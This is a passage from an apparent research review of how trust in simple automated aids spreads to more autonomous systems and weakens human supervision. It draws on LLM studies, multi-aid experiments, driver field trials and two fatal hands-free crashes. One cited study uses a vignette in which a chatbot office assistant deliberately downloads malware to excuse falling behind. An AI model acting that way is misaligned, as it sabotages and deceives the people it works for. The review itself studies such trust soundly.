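People often infer nothing from a single answer when the tasks vary more widely. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 judgements using questions from 79 tasks, including law, mathematics and logic puzzles. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, they left it unchanged. The researchers had to search for pairs that did change people's estimates and collect more of those.

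This is evidence against a strong version of the second premise, in which any success makes people trust an AI with everything. It does not contradict the findings of Biswas and colleagues, whose participants saw ten answers from one assistant before the task changed.

Wrong answers had more influence than right ones. Vafa and colleagues trained a program on the judgements to predict when people would revise an estimate, and it predicted a 46% chance of revision after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. Both figures may be too high for ordinary use because the researchers deliberately included many pairs that changed people's minds in the training data. The difference between the figures is therefore more informative than their level.

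Vafa and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether people choose suitable questions for a model. They give the example of two models that are both perfect at arithmetic. One can do nothing else, and its user soon learns to give it only arithmetic. The other can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus. Its user reasonably concludes that it is good at mathematics in general, gives it all three kinds of question, and gets more wrong answers than the first user. The second model is at least as good as the first on every question, yet it does worse in use because it fails where nobody would expect it to.

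Vafa and colleagues looked for this effect in eight real models by comparing their answers with the beliefs the program predicted. GPT-4 matched people's expectations best when users were assumed to rely on a model they thought more than 50% likely to be right, and worst when the threshold was 99%. But the scores at 99% ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392, and no real user made these choices, so GPT-4's last place there means little by itself.

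### Projecting human difficulty onto AI

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) argue in *Human Learning about AI* that some successes affect trust more than others because people judge an AI as they would judge a person taking a test. People assume that the AI has a general level of ability and that tasks that are hard for humans are also hard for the AI.

Under these assumptions, a success on a hard problem reveals more than a success on an easy one. Suppose a strong test-taker solves 60% of hard problems and 95% of easy ones, while a weak test-taker solves 20% and 80%. Solving a hard problem then triples the odds that the test-taker is strong, while solving an easy one multiplies them by only 1.2. Failures reveal more on easy problems, where a failure cuts the odds to a quarter, than on hard ones, where it cuts them in half.

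Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with 414 multiple-choice problems from an international mathematics exam. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) solved 82% of them and did about equally well on those people found easy and those they found hard. When 911 people estimated its chance of solving particular problems, they expected about 90% on the easiest and 65% on the hardest. For every 10 points harder a problem was for humans, they expected ChatGPT to do about 3 points worse, while 222 others who judged a human test-taker expected a drop of nearly 7 points. The estimates for ChatGPT were close to its true accuracy on average, but participants wrongly expected it to fail more often on the problems that people found hard.

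The researchers then showed people ChatGPT's answer to one problem and asked again about another, which was always hard. They estimated that a success on one of the study's hard problems raised expectations about 13 points more than a success on one of its easy ones. A failure lowered expectations about 5 points more if the problem was easy. Dreyfuss and Raux acknowledge that hard successes may also have counted for more because those problems were more like the hard one people were asked about next.

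These results agree with Soh and colleagues' finding that success on an easy task leaves people less sure about a harder one. They suggest that a good simple aid increases trust in a more demanding system only a little, if people see the aid's work as easy. But a novice who watches a completion tool write a complicated search pattern in a second would think the tool had solved a hard problem, and may conclude that the agent can handle anything.

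In a second experiment, people made 60 choices about whether to give a problem to a human or an AI, and learned after each choice whether it had succeeded. Some problems were hard for people and others were easy. The AI was right 66% of the time on both kinds, while humans were right 23% of the time on hard problems and 78% on easy ones, so the best policy was to use the AI only for hard problems. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 34% of participants ended up choosing it for both kinds. When the researchers presented it as a plain "black box", 15% did.

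This is the clearest case in these experiments of trust carried over from one task leading people to rely on an AI where they should not, and they kept doing so through many rounds of feedback. But the trust moved from hard tasks to easy ones, whereas moving from code completion to an agent means going from easier tasks to harder ones. Dreyfuss and Raux also chose the success rates to make this over-adoption as likely as possible, so the 34% does not estimate how common it is in ordinary use.

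They found a similar reaction to mistakes outside the laboratory, with a real chatbot that gives parenting advice. Parents and expectant parents saw equally useless answers, but some were mistakes that a person might also make. If someone asks which car seat to buy, for example, advice on where to install it is a more human mistake than advice on baby food. After the less human mistakes, 39% of participants asked for a link to the chatbot instead of to parenting articles, compared with 49% after the more human ones. The chatbot's answers were mostly rated highly, so participants who avoided it because of a less human mistake may have trusted it too little.

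### Do the results hold for newer AI?

GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the other models in these studies are long out of date, and we can't use their mistakes to predict those of current systems. For instance, GPT-3.5 performed about equally well on easy and hard problems, but this may not be true of any model now in use. Dreyfuss and Raux say they don't mean this finding as a general claim about AI.

Newer AI systems still perform unevenly. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a review from July, cites a survey in which robots succeeded at only 12% of real household tasks while software agents' scores rose sharply. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes language models that pass one test of a concept but fail another that would be easy for anyone who understood it. For example, a model might define a metaphor correctly but be bad at recognising one. As long as such gaps exist,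 people who expect an AI's abilities to go together as a human's do will sometimes be wrong.

Vafa and colleagues warn that the way people draw inferences may also change as users learn more about what language models can do, and they recommend collecting such judgements repeatedly. Biswas and colleagues' study is recent, and because its AI was scripted, the carry-over they found does not depend on the quality of any particular model.

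*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) is the closest later test of the idea about human difficulty. The experiment varied whether an AI made its errors on easy or hard tasks, and it confirmed that people use an AI less after seeing more errors. The paper also separates the influence of whether the pattern of errors fits what people expected from the influence of how sure they are of what the tool can do. It leaves to future research how error patterns carry over between kinds of work, such as writing and coding.

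### From an aid people check to a system that acts alone

The tasks in these experiments differ in kind or in difficulty, but no experiment moves people from an aid whose work they check to a system that acts alone. In Soh and colleagues' experiments, the robot and the car acted alone in every demonstration, and participants had nothing to supervise. In all three of Biswas and colleagues' tasks, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, and they always saw the correct answer afterwards. In the other studies, people judged answers to questions or chose between them.

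Varying a task's difficulty is a poor substitute for varying the tool's autonomy. If the programmer regards unsupervised work as a much harder task than code completion, her trust should carry over only weakly, as it did from easy problems to hard ones. But if the same tool writes the same kind of code and just no longer waits for approval, she may not see the task as different and could apply nearly all of her old trust to it. To find out, researchers could keep the model and the coding task the same and vary only whether the tool waits for approval.

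## When people treat separate aids as one system

The programmer's completion tool and her agent may be in the same editor and have the same logo. If she thinks of them as one product, she may trust both equally without considering how similar their tasks are. Researchers have studied such system-wide trust mainly by giving people several aids at once and making one of them unreliable. Trust is component-specific if people lose confidence only in the faulty aid, and system-wide if they lose confidence in the others too.

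In theory, pooling should lower trust in good aids and raise trust in bad ones. Suppose one aid is always right, another is right 75% of the time, and a user judges both by their average, 87.5%. She undertrusts the perfect aid by 12.5 points and overtrusts the faulty one by the same amount. With seven perfect aids and one that is right 70% of the time, the average is about 96%, so she undertrusts each perfect aid by only 4 points but overtrusts the faulty one by 26. The programmer would overtrust an undependable agent in the same way if she pooled it with a set of dependable tools. Most of the experiments, however, report what happens to trust in the good aids.

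### Faulty aids among perfect ones

Keller and Rice (2009), in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, had 36 people monitor two gauges, each with an automated aid to help spot failures, while they did a tracking task that simulated flying a drone. According to Rice, Winter and colleagues (2016), in *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?*, the aids were right 100%, 85% or 75% of the time, depending on the condition, and participants could agree with them or ignore them. Participants seemed to combine their experience of both aids into a single estimate for the whole system, so an unreliable aid lowered their trust in a perfect one.

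With only two gauges, the faulty aid made up half of the system. People might judge a faulty aid separately if it made up a smaller share. Rice and Geels tested this in 2010 with four gauges, three with perfect aids and one with an imperfect aid. They also dropped the second task, so participants only had to attend to the gauges. Rice and colleagues report that the faulty aid still affected how people treated the others.

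Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice (2013), in *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, increased the number of gauges to eight. Seven aids were always right and one was right 70% of the time. Its errors were either false alarms (reporting a failure that had not happened) or misses (not reporting a real one). Both kinds of error made people depend less on the seven perfect aids, but false alarms had the larger effect. An agent that silently leaves a job unfinished is more like an aid that misses a failure, so its errors may reduce people's trust in other tools less than false alarms would.

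Treating separate aids as one system has drawbacks even when most of the aids are good. Lopez, Watkins and Pak (2022), in *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, review evidence that doing so can make people respond more slowly, perform worse and check the aids more often. Extra checking wastes effort when an aid is perfect, but it is the opposite of the lapse in supervision we would expect from the argument about autonomous systems.

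### When people keep aids apart

Some of the earliest experiments found that people judged each aid separately. In 1992 and 1994, Lee and Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant with three subsystems, which they could control by hand or leave on automatic. One subsystem sometimes failed while the other two worked perfectly, and people's trust in one could change while their trust in the others stayed the same. Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan also found separate judgements in 2000.

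Lopez and colleagues point out that these three studies were the only ones to run over several days. Most of the others gave inexperienced students less than an hour with the system. Pooling may therefore be a beginner's shortcut that fades with practice, though nobody has tested this directly. The programmer is experienced with completions but new to her agent.

People may also pool aids because they have no practical way to use each one differently. Many experiments that found pooling gave people a hard task, a second task or little time. This can't be the whole explanation, because Rice and Geels found pooling without a second task.

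People seem to treat aids as one system even when the aids look different. In a 2018 experiment that Lopez and colleagues describe, Kluck and colleagues gave people four drones that either looked alike or differed in colour, size and wing shape. Participants treated the four as one system in both cases, perhaps because they noticed the differences but still thought of each one as a drone. In another experiment, Walliser, de Visser and Shaw gave people feedback on every component. The feedback stopped them from trusting all the components equally, but the faulty one still lowered trust in the rest.

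Such disagreements are common in research on trust. *Trust in systems* (Atchley, Barr and colleagues, 2024) reviews the wider literature, including work on how trust spreads between systems, and lists 17 open questions.

### One voice or four

Lopez and colleagues tried a stronger way to distinguish aids from one another. They had 82 students adjust the lights in four rooms of a simulated smart home. For each room, participants could either move a slider themselves or have a voice assistant do it. Half had one assistant for the whole house, and the other half had four, each with its own name and voice.

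The automation in all four rooms worked perfectly for the first 12 trials. In the next 48, the living room's automation failed 40% of the time, while the other three rooms' automation kept working. Participants rated their trust in each room's automation from 0 to 100 after each phase. The researchers also recorded use, the share of trials in which a participant handed a room to an assistant.

| | One voice, before fault | One voice, after | Four voices, before fault | Four voices, after |
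|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in living room | 47 | 21 | 45 | 24 |
| Trust in other rooms (average) | 46 | 65 | 45 | 42 |
| Use of living room | 35% | 28% | 35% | 22% |
| Use of other rooms (average) | 34% | 51% | 36% | 35% |

With four voices, trust fell significantly only for the faulty living room. With one voice, it changed for every room, which Lopez and colleagues take as a sign of system-wide trust. But trust in the three working rooms went up, and it should have gone down if participants were pooling their trust across rooms. Participants with one voice also ended up further from trusting all the rooms equally. They trusted the working rooms 44 points more than the faulty one, compared with 18 points for participants with four voices.

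A faulty room may have made the others look better by comparison. Lopez and colleagues also consider whether trust in the working rooms rose because it was catching up with their perfect record. Trust started below 50 although nothing had failed, and at that point the average participant had handed over each room only about four times. But with four voices, the working rooms performed just as well and trust in them did not rise.

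Overall, people also used the living room less and the other rooms more once the fault appeared, and the number of voices made no significant difference. On average, though, use of the working rooms rose only when the rooms shared one voice, which resembles the pattern in the trust ratings. Participants varied so much that the experiment can't rule out an effect of the voices on use, but it gives little support for one. It also can't show whether other shared features, such as a product name that covers several functions of a car, would work as a shared voice did.

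### From one failed machine to all machines

Distrust can spread even to devices that people know nothing about. Rice and colleagues asked 94 Americans to imagine a flight, and in one version the oxygen masks dropped by mistake. Participants then rated their trust in the masks' automation and in four other devices, including the autopilot and the landing gear. Another 120 people imagined driving a rental car, and in one version the low-fuel light came on although the tank was almost full. They rated their trust in devices such as the cruise control and the antilock brakes.

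Rice and colleagues report that in both experiments, a failure also lowered trust in the working devices. Their main statistical test combines the failed device with the four others, so it doesn't show how much of the drop came from the failed device alone. *Using System-wide Trust Theory to Analyze Passenger Loss of Trust* (Winter, Rice and Reid, 2014) reports that in an earlier version of the flight scenario, trust in most of the other devices fell nearly as much as trust in the masks.

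Rice and colleagues also examined who generalises most. Of about a dozen characteristics, including age, sex, income and knowledge of automation, the only one that predicted the loss of trust in working devices was how negatively people feel when automation fails. It accounted for 21% of the variation in the flight scenario and 18% in the car scenario. Emotion may therefore explain part of the effect. But a passenger might also reason that an airline with faulty masks is careless about maintenance, which would make some doubt about the landing gear sensible.

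Similar effects appear with algorithms that run on separate machines. *One Bad Apple* (Richardson, Sachin and Schecter, 2024) studied people who used several algorithms for different tasks. According to Biswas and colleagues' summary, poor performance by one algorithm made people less willing to use unrelated ones. Richardson and colleagues propose that this happens through collective efficacy, a belief in what people and AI can achieve together. A bad forecast may lower that belief and so make every other algorithm less appealing.

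People also seem to generalise more from one AI's error to other AI systems than from a comparable human error to other people. *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found this difference in four experiments in different settings. It seemed to come from a belief that AI is inflexible and can't learn from its mistakes. Longoni and colleagues had found a similar difference in 13 experiments about government welfare programmes, with more than 3,000 participants.

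Generalising from one AI product to another may be partly reasonable, since both can run on the same underlying model, while two human assistants share nothing so specific.

Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024), in *The AI Double Standard*, looked at misconduct instead of mistakes. In their first experiment, about 720 people read about an office assistant, either a human or a chatbot. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind. Compared with readers of a neutral version, readers of that version thought worse of such assistants in general, whether human or chatbot.

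In a second experiment with 684 people, the assistant had a name, and participants judged all AIs and all humans. This time, the bad opinion spread from the AI to other AIs but not from the human to other humans. Participants had judged the AI assistant less harshly than the human one, so a worse opinion of the AI assistant does not explain the wider spread. The name did not stop people from generalising, although Manoli and colleagues had also broadened the group being judged. These are moral judgements, and doubts about whether a system is ethical may spread differently from doubts about whether it works.

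### Does trust spread from a good aid?

Nearly all of these experiments start with a failure, so they can't establish the second premise, which is that trust spreads from a success. If a bad completion tool makes the programmer distrust her agent, she will check it more closely, and the harm is mostly wasted time. Vafa and colleagues' participants also changed their estimates more often after wrong answers than after right ones, so good experiences may spread less than bad ones.

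The smart-home experiment gives no sign that good aids protect trust in a bad one. Trust in the living room fell by 26 points with one voice and 21 with four. If people with a single assistant had judged the rooms as one system, their loss of trust should have been smaller, because the other three rooms worked perfectly.

Ross (2008), in *Moderators Of Trust And Reliance Across Multiple Decision Aids*, tested the upward direction directly. She had 329 people watch two video feeds from vehicles searching an office building and decide whether each clip showed a terrorist, a civilian, a bomb or an empty room. Each feed had its own aid that recommended an answer, except in a control group. The aids were both weak (right 75% of the time), both strong (right 95% of the time), or one of each. Ross told participants that the aids were two students, two identical robots or two different robots, but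 a computer program made all the recommendations.

People trusted a weak aid more when the other aid was strong (an average of 6.03 on a 9-point scale) than when it was also weak (5.59). This would be expected if people treat separate aids as one system, but the statistical evidence is weak. Ross got a p-value of 0.04 from a one-tailed test, which checks for a difference only in the predicted direction. A test for a difference in either direction would have given about 0.09, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

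The increase also depended on what people thought the aids were. When they believed they were working with two students, their trust in the weak aid rose from 5.40 to 6.30. With two different robots, it rose from 5.71 to 6.15, which was not statistically significant. With two identical robots, it hardly changed, from 5.63 to 5.67. This doesn't fit well with the idea of pooling, because identical robots should be the easiest to treat as one system.

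People did not rely more on the weak aid when it had a strong partner, but their agreement with the strong aid fell from 85% to 83% when its partner was weak. In their behaviour, then, only distrust spread from one aid to the other. Agreement is an imprecise measure of reliance, because a participant who ignored both aids and judged the clips well would still agree more often with the better aid.

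Ross's aids only gave advice, and participants had to confirm every answer. She suggests that with more autonomous aids, people might stop thinking through each case themselves, which could increase the effect on reliance. Her participants also rated their trust only after 60 trials, when the weak aid had already made about 15 mistakes, but the programmer has to decide how closely to supervise her agent before she has seen it make any mistakes.

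## How drivers' supervision changes as they gain experience

The third premise is that trust carried over from simpler tools reduces supervision. This is easier to test with drivers than with programmers, because a camera can record where a driver looks and what she does with her hands, while it is hard to observe how closely a programmer reads an agent's changes. The fourth premise is that supervision would have caught the failures that matter. This is also easier to test with drivers, because investigators can often work out how long a driver had to react.

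Most road studies follow drivers as they get used to one system. When these drivers supervise the system less over time, this suggests that their trust in it has grown, not that they carried trust over from a simpler aid. Researchers have rarely compared drivers who differ in their earlier experience with a simpler aid.

### Distraction after weeks of use

*Understanding the Impact of Technology* (AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, 2019) draws on two studies that filmed people's everyday driving. Virginia Tech researchers compared people who owned a car with driver assistance, such as adaptive cruise control and lane-keeping assistance, with people who borrowed one for four weeks. The owners were nearly twice as likely to drive distracted, for example by texting or adjusting the radio, with the systems on as with them off, according to the business magazine DBusiness. The borrowers were less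 likely to be distracted with the systems on. The researchers suggest that drivers stay alert during a novelty phase, while they test the systems, and later trust them too much.

If so, this is trust growth. But the researchers compared two groups rather than following the same people from one phase to the next, and people who choose to buy such a car may differ from those who borrow one.

Carey's *Trust but Verify* describes later research by the AAA Foundation in which attention tended to drop after weeks of use, but drivers also used the systems more when the highway demanded less of them. Some of the extra distraction may therefore come from easy driving, when people would have looked at their phones anyway. Easy driving may also partly explain a 2021 result by Noble and colleagues, cited in DeGuzman and Donmez's *Knowledge of and Trust in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, that drivers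 were five times as likely to browse on their phones with cruise control and lane keeping both on as with both off.

In *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and MIT lent ten volunteers a Volvo and tracked how their driving changed over the month. The drivers could use adaptive cruise control alone or Pilot Assist, a Level 2 feature that also steers. The longer they used Pilot Assist, the more likely they were to handle a phone or take both hands off the wheel. With cruise control alone, they did so about as often as in manual driving, or less.

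The best-known figures from this trial come from IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020). It first reported that after a month with Pilot Assist, drivers were more than twice as likely to be disengaged as at the start, and more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as in manual driving. IIHS later found errors in its video coding and raised the figures to more than 3 and 17. The correction describes both as changes over the month. But in a later analysis of the same ten drivers, the 17-fold figure is a comparison with manual driving during the last two weeks, and the odds of driving with both hands off rose about 9.5-fold over time. The 17-fold figure is also very imprecise, with a plausible range from about 3 to 88.

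That later analysis, *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024), added 19 drivers. It kept the drivers in three groups because Volvo updated the car's software twice during the research. The table gives the share of highway time drivers spent doing something else with their eyes and hands, such as using a phone, eating or grooming.

| Group and mode | Distracted, weeks 1–2 | Distracted, weeks 3–4 | Hours of driving, weeks 3–4 |
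|---|---|---|---|
| A, manual | 12.1% | 16.8% | 13.6 |
| A, cruise control alone | 7.6% | 9.8% | 0.9 |
| A, Pilot Assist | 5.7% | 18.8% | 1.0 |
| B, manual | 12.8% | 9.6% | 9.2 |
| B, cruise control alone | 14.7% | 16.3% | 0.8 |
| B, Pilot Assist | 7.4% | 24.7% | 0.6 |
| C, manual | 15.2% | 18.7% | 17.1 |
| C, cruise control alone | 18.7% | 17.9% | 8.2 |
| C, Pilot Assist | 31.8% | 33.7% | 7.9 |

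Groups A and B fit the idea of a novelty phase. With Pilot Assist on, drivers were at first less distracted than in manual driving, but after two weeks they were more distracted. Cruise control alone made much less difference. The shift with Pilot Assist may reflect growing trust, though it may have another cause.

But the evidence for the increase is weak. Group B's 24.7% comes from about 36 minutes of driving by ten people. That is about nine minutes of distraction, and one long meal could account for much of it. Group A's overall increase was not statistically significant. Drivers in all three groups also used Pilot Assist less in the second half of the month. If cautious drivers stopped using it while trusting ones continued, average distraction would rise even if nobody's behaviour had changed. Reagan and colleagues think this probably did exaggerate the difference.

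### Distraction from the start

From the beginning, drivers in Group C were distracted for about a third of the time they used Pilot Assist, and this share hardly changed. Their data are the most reliable because they used Pilot Assist for 26 hours in total, compared with less than six hours for the other two groups combined.

The researchers recruited group C, unlike groups A and B, from people who drove a lot on highways, and the group's updated software kept steering in places where the earlier version had stopped. When introduced to the car, groups A and B heard mainly about what the systems could not do, while group C heard about their benefits and watched a researcher demonstrate them. Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* that driving a lot on roads where the system works well may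 have led to group C's early distraction. The upbeat introduction is an equally plausible cause, which would mean the drivers' trust came from what they had been told.

Trust carried over from cruise control is a less likely explanation, because only two of the nine drivers in group C had ever used it. In the whole trial, 22 of the 29 drivers had never used it.

The closest thing to evidence of transfer on the road is a 2016 experiment by Naujoks and colleagues. According to Reagan and colleagues, drivers in the experiment who had used cruise control before did more side tasks when driving with partial automation, as the second and third premises together predict. But Reagan and colleagues point out that people who have used cruise control may also be people who drive long distances on highways and have more attention to spare there, which could also explain the result.

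In a field study, McDonnell and colleagues measured drivers' mental workload on a first drive with partial automation and again after six weeks of everyday use. Reagan and colleagues report that workload on the first drive was about the same with the system on as in manual driving, but after six weeks it was higher with the system on. Workload had fallen since the first drive only on the less demanding of the interstate highways. These results are evidence against a general decline in attention. However, workload is an indirect measure of supervision, because a driver who keeps switching between the road and a phone may be working hard but supervising badly.

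### Learning to satisfy the warnings

Drivers can also learn to look attentive. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes 14 first-time users of partial automation who drove a Tesla for a month. Autopilot monitored them only through a sensor that detected slight turns of the wheel. If they did not respond to a first reminder in time, the system issued louder and more urgent alerts.

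Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of first reminders rose by 26%, while the rate of escalated alerts fell by 64%. In the seconds around each reminder, the drivers also came to look away from the road more, do more side tasks and have both hands off the wheel more often. Some had worked out how long they could wait before nudging the wheel. Counting only the escalated alerts would therefore give the false impression that supervision had improved.

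These changes all occurred within one system, and drivers may have been learning how the reminders worked as much as coming to trust the car's driving. The fall in escalations is based on only 72 events in about 12,000 miles, and one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 times that the car locked someone out of Autopilot. Reminders are also a poor measure of inattention, because about half of the warnings came when the driver had at least one hand on the wheel.

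### What drivers think their cars can do

*Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems* (Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli, 2024) surveyed about 200 regular users each of General Motors' Super Cruise, Tesla's Autopilot and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. All three are Level 2 systems, so the driver must supervise constantly. Yet 53% of Super Cruise users, 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of ProPILOT Assist users said they were comfortable treating their car as self-driving (IIHS, *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving*, 2022). All three groups also said they were more likely to do other things with the system on than when driving unassisted.

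The IIHS survey answers show widespread overtrust among regular users, but they don't show that experience produced it. IIHS asked people only once, so their beliefs when they bought the car are unknown. The survey would also have missed people who tried the system and disliked it, since they would not be regular users. The answers don't measure how closely drivers watched the road.

The difference between 53% and 12% is even harder to interpret. Most Super Cruise owners were over 50, a quarter of Autopilot owners were under 35, and men were a majority in both groups but not among ProPILOT owners. Of the three systems, only Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel for long periods. IIHS suspects that design and marketing contributed to the difference, and Mueller and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to other owners.

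There is better evidence that first-hand experience can correct inflated expectations. *Changes in Trust after Driving Level 2 Automated Cars* (Walker, Boelhouwer and colleagues, 2018) studied 106 employees of the Dutch infrastructure ministry who had never been in a Level 2 car. Each drove for about 20 minutes on a motorway, a rural road and a city street, with an expert in the passenger seat. Before the drive, right after it and two weeks later, they rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted the car to handle each of 12 situations without them.

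Drivers' trust rose for ordinary motorway traffic (from 4.21 to 4.62) and for a car ahead braking hard, both of which all the cars could handle. It fell in five other situations, including motorway bends (from 3.63 to 2.81), heavy rain (2.96 to 2.57) and a deer on the road (2.69 to 2.20). Most of the drivers had felt the car struggle in a tight bend, but none had met a deer. They may have generalised from the bends, or learned about the other limits from the expert.

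Much of the initial overtrust disappeared within 20 minutes, whatever its source. If new drivers carry over too much trust from cruise control but lose it on their first drive, it has little time to cause harm.

This is less reassuring for two reasons. First, an expert who explains the car's limits, on a route that exposes some of them, teaches drivers more than weeks of smooth commuting would. Second, trust rose for ordinary motorway driving, where people mostly use these systems and where the Volvo drivers became distracted. A driver can learn to distrust the car in bends and still stop watching it on straight roads. Walker and colleagues measured trust, not supervision, so their results don't rule out a later decline in supervision.

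Drivers do not seem to learn much about these systems' limits from long experience. DeGuzman and Donmez surveyed 102 owners of cars with cruise control or lane keeping and 262 people who had never used either. The owners knew no more than the non-users about what the systems could and couldn't do, and they were more inclined to answer that the systems could handle a situation. Owning the car may have made them optimistic, or optimistic people may be more likely to buy such cars. In an earlier analysis of part of the same data, trial and error was the only learning method associated with a better understanding of cruise control. This fits Walker and colleagues' result, since people learn a system's limits from experience only if they encounter them.

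### Eyes on the road, but no reaction

In all the field studies, supervision roughly means looking at the road with hands free to steer. Victor and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, found that this is not enough. They ran three test-track experiments with 106 drivers, using a car that drove itself very reliably but still needed supervision. After 30 minutes, the car ahead changed lanes and revealed an obstacle, either a stationary car or a garbage bag.

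Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel. But 21 of 76 (28%) still drove into the obstacle while looking at it, although the researchers had told them about the system's limits and their responsibility to supervise it. According to DeGuzman and Donmez, many of those who crashed said in interviews afterwards that they had trusted or expected the car to handle the situation.

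This makes the third premise more worrying in one way, because an eye-tracking camera would have recorded all 21 drivers as attentive. Field studies that count glances may therefore underestimate how much trust reduces supervision. But the experiment does not show that trust transfers from a simpler aid, because the drivers trusted the car they had just been using, whether that trust came from those 30 minutes or from earlier beliefs. People may also take more risks on a test track, where they can assume the researchers will keep them safe.

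A simulator experiment from the same year comes closer to isolating trust as the cause. DeGuzman and Donmez describe how Körber, Baseler and Bengler gave some drivers an introduction to an automated driving system that played down its limits, and gave others one that emphasised them. The first group trusted the system more, looked less at the road and more at a second task, and took longer to take over when a stationary vehicle appeared ahead.

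Because the researchers assigned the introductions, this is good evidence that raising trust before first use reduces supervision. Trust carried over from cruise control would also be present before first use, so it might have the same effect. However, the introductions also told people different things about how often they would need to act, and a driver who expects fewer emergencies has a reason to look away even if her general trust in the car is unchanged.

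### Two fatal crashes

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, examined two 2024 crashes in which a Ford Mustang Mach-E hit stationary vehicles at highway speed. Both cars were using BlueCruise, a Level 2 system, in hands-free mode. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026) reconstructs the crashes, largely from the cars' recordings.

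On the evening of February 24, 2024, a 44-year-old man was driving on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, following directions to a charging station, when he hit a Honda that had stopped in his lane and killed its driver. He was traveling at 74.7 mph in a 70 mph zone, and neither he nor the car braked or steered away. The car had alerted him to look at the road 29 seconds before the crash and again 8 seconds before. In the last five seconds he looked mostly at the central screen, for 1 to 1.6 seconds at a time, and his last glance at the road lasted 0.2 seconds. The NTSB report gives his total time looking ahead in those five seconds as no more than 0.4 seconds in one part and about 1 second in another.

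The NTSB concluded that the driver was distracted because of overreliance on the automation, which it defines as using an automated system without monitoring it properly or in situations it isn't designed for. This definition describes behaviour rather than trust, so the explanation is partly circular, since a driver who isn't watching the road is overreliant by definition. The NTSB had some further evidence about his state of mind. He had ignored the road long enough to trigger two alerts, and he seemed to understand how BlueCruise worked and its limits.

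The driver had bought the car new, had covered nearly 12,000 miles in it, and talked knowledgeably to Ford about BlueCruise after the crash, so the NTSB ruled out inexperience with the car as a factor. But if complacency comes from a long good record, his experience may have contributed to the crash. His trust would then have grown within one car, although he also switched between BlueCruise and cruise control alone on that trip, and nobody can tell how much of his trust came from each.

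The miles he had driven could easily have misled him about this danger. BlueCruise uses the car's adaptive cruise control to manage speed. Ford designed the cruise control so that, above 65 mph, it does not slow down for a vehicle its sensors have never detected moving, because false alarms could make the car brake suddenly in traffic. The owner's manual does not mention this limit. A driver could follow moving cars for years without discovering it, and even a perfect record with cruise control would be no evidence that BlueCruise would stop for a stationary Honda.

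The second crash is much weaker evidence. At 3:16 a.m. on March 3, 2024, a 23-year-old woman was driving at about 72 mph through a work zone on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia, where the limit was 45. She hit a parked Hyundai and pushed it into a Toyota that had broken down. The drivers of the Hyundai and the Toyota died. Again, neither the woman nor her car braked or steered away.

The NTSB estimates that her blood alcohol level was 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice the 0.08 at which Pennsylvania law presumes a driver is impaired. She had also used cannabis at some point. A photograph from inside the car shows her holding what looks like a phone in front of her, and the driver monitoring system recorded her as looking at the road. The NTSB named alcohol, distraction and overreliance as causes, and speeding as a contributing factor. A drunk driver who was speeding and looking at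 a phone could have hit the Hyundai in a car with no automation. The NTSB could not establish how much experience she had with the car, so her case cannot show how supervision changes with experience.

### Would an attentive driver have stopped?

Comparing how far ahead the driver could see with the car's stopping distance gives a rough check of the fourth premise. The NTSB cites a simulator experiment in which drivers who had looked away for more than 1.6 seconds took 2 seconds on average to respond to a hazard. This check therefore assumes that a driver takes 2 seconds to react, then brakes hard on a dry road, at 0.7 times the acceleration of gravity.

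| | Speed | Clear view ahead | Distance needed to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Antonio | 75 mph | 1,300 ft | 490 ft |
| Philadelphia, as driven | 71 mph | 524 ft | 450 ft |
| Philadelphia, at the speed limit | 45 mph | 524 ft | 230 ft |

The San Antonio crash supports the fourth premise. The driver had about 12 seconds to see the stopped Honda and could have stopped with plenty of room. Another driver had come up behind the Honda shortly before and changed lanes to avoid it. A stopped car is unexpected and hard to recognise in sparse traffic at night, but even a driver who took several extra seconds to recognise it could have stopped in time.

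In Philadelphia, the margin at 71 mph was about 75 feet, which the car covered in 0.7 seconds. Another car ahead of the Ford had swerved around the stopped vehicles, so the driver's clear view may have been shorter. The NTSB says an attentive driver at the speed limit would probably have had time to at least begin to avoid the crash. At 71 mph, even a sober driver watching the road might have hit the Hyundai, though probably at a lower speed.

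The driver's attention mattered more because the other safeguards did not help in either case. Automatic emergency braking was on in both cars but did not activate, and in Philadelphia the software called for a collision warning only in the last 0.2 seconds. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current systems of this type to react to a stationary vehicle in such conditions.

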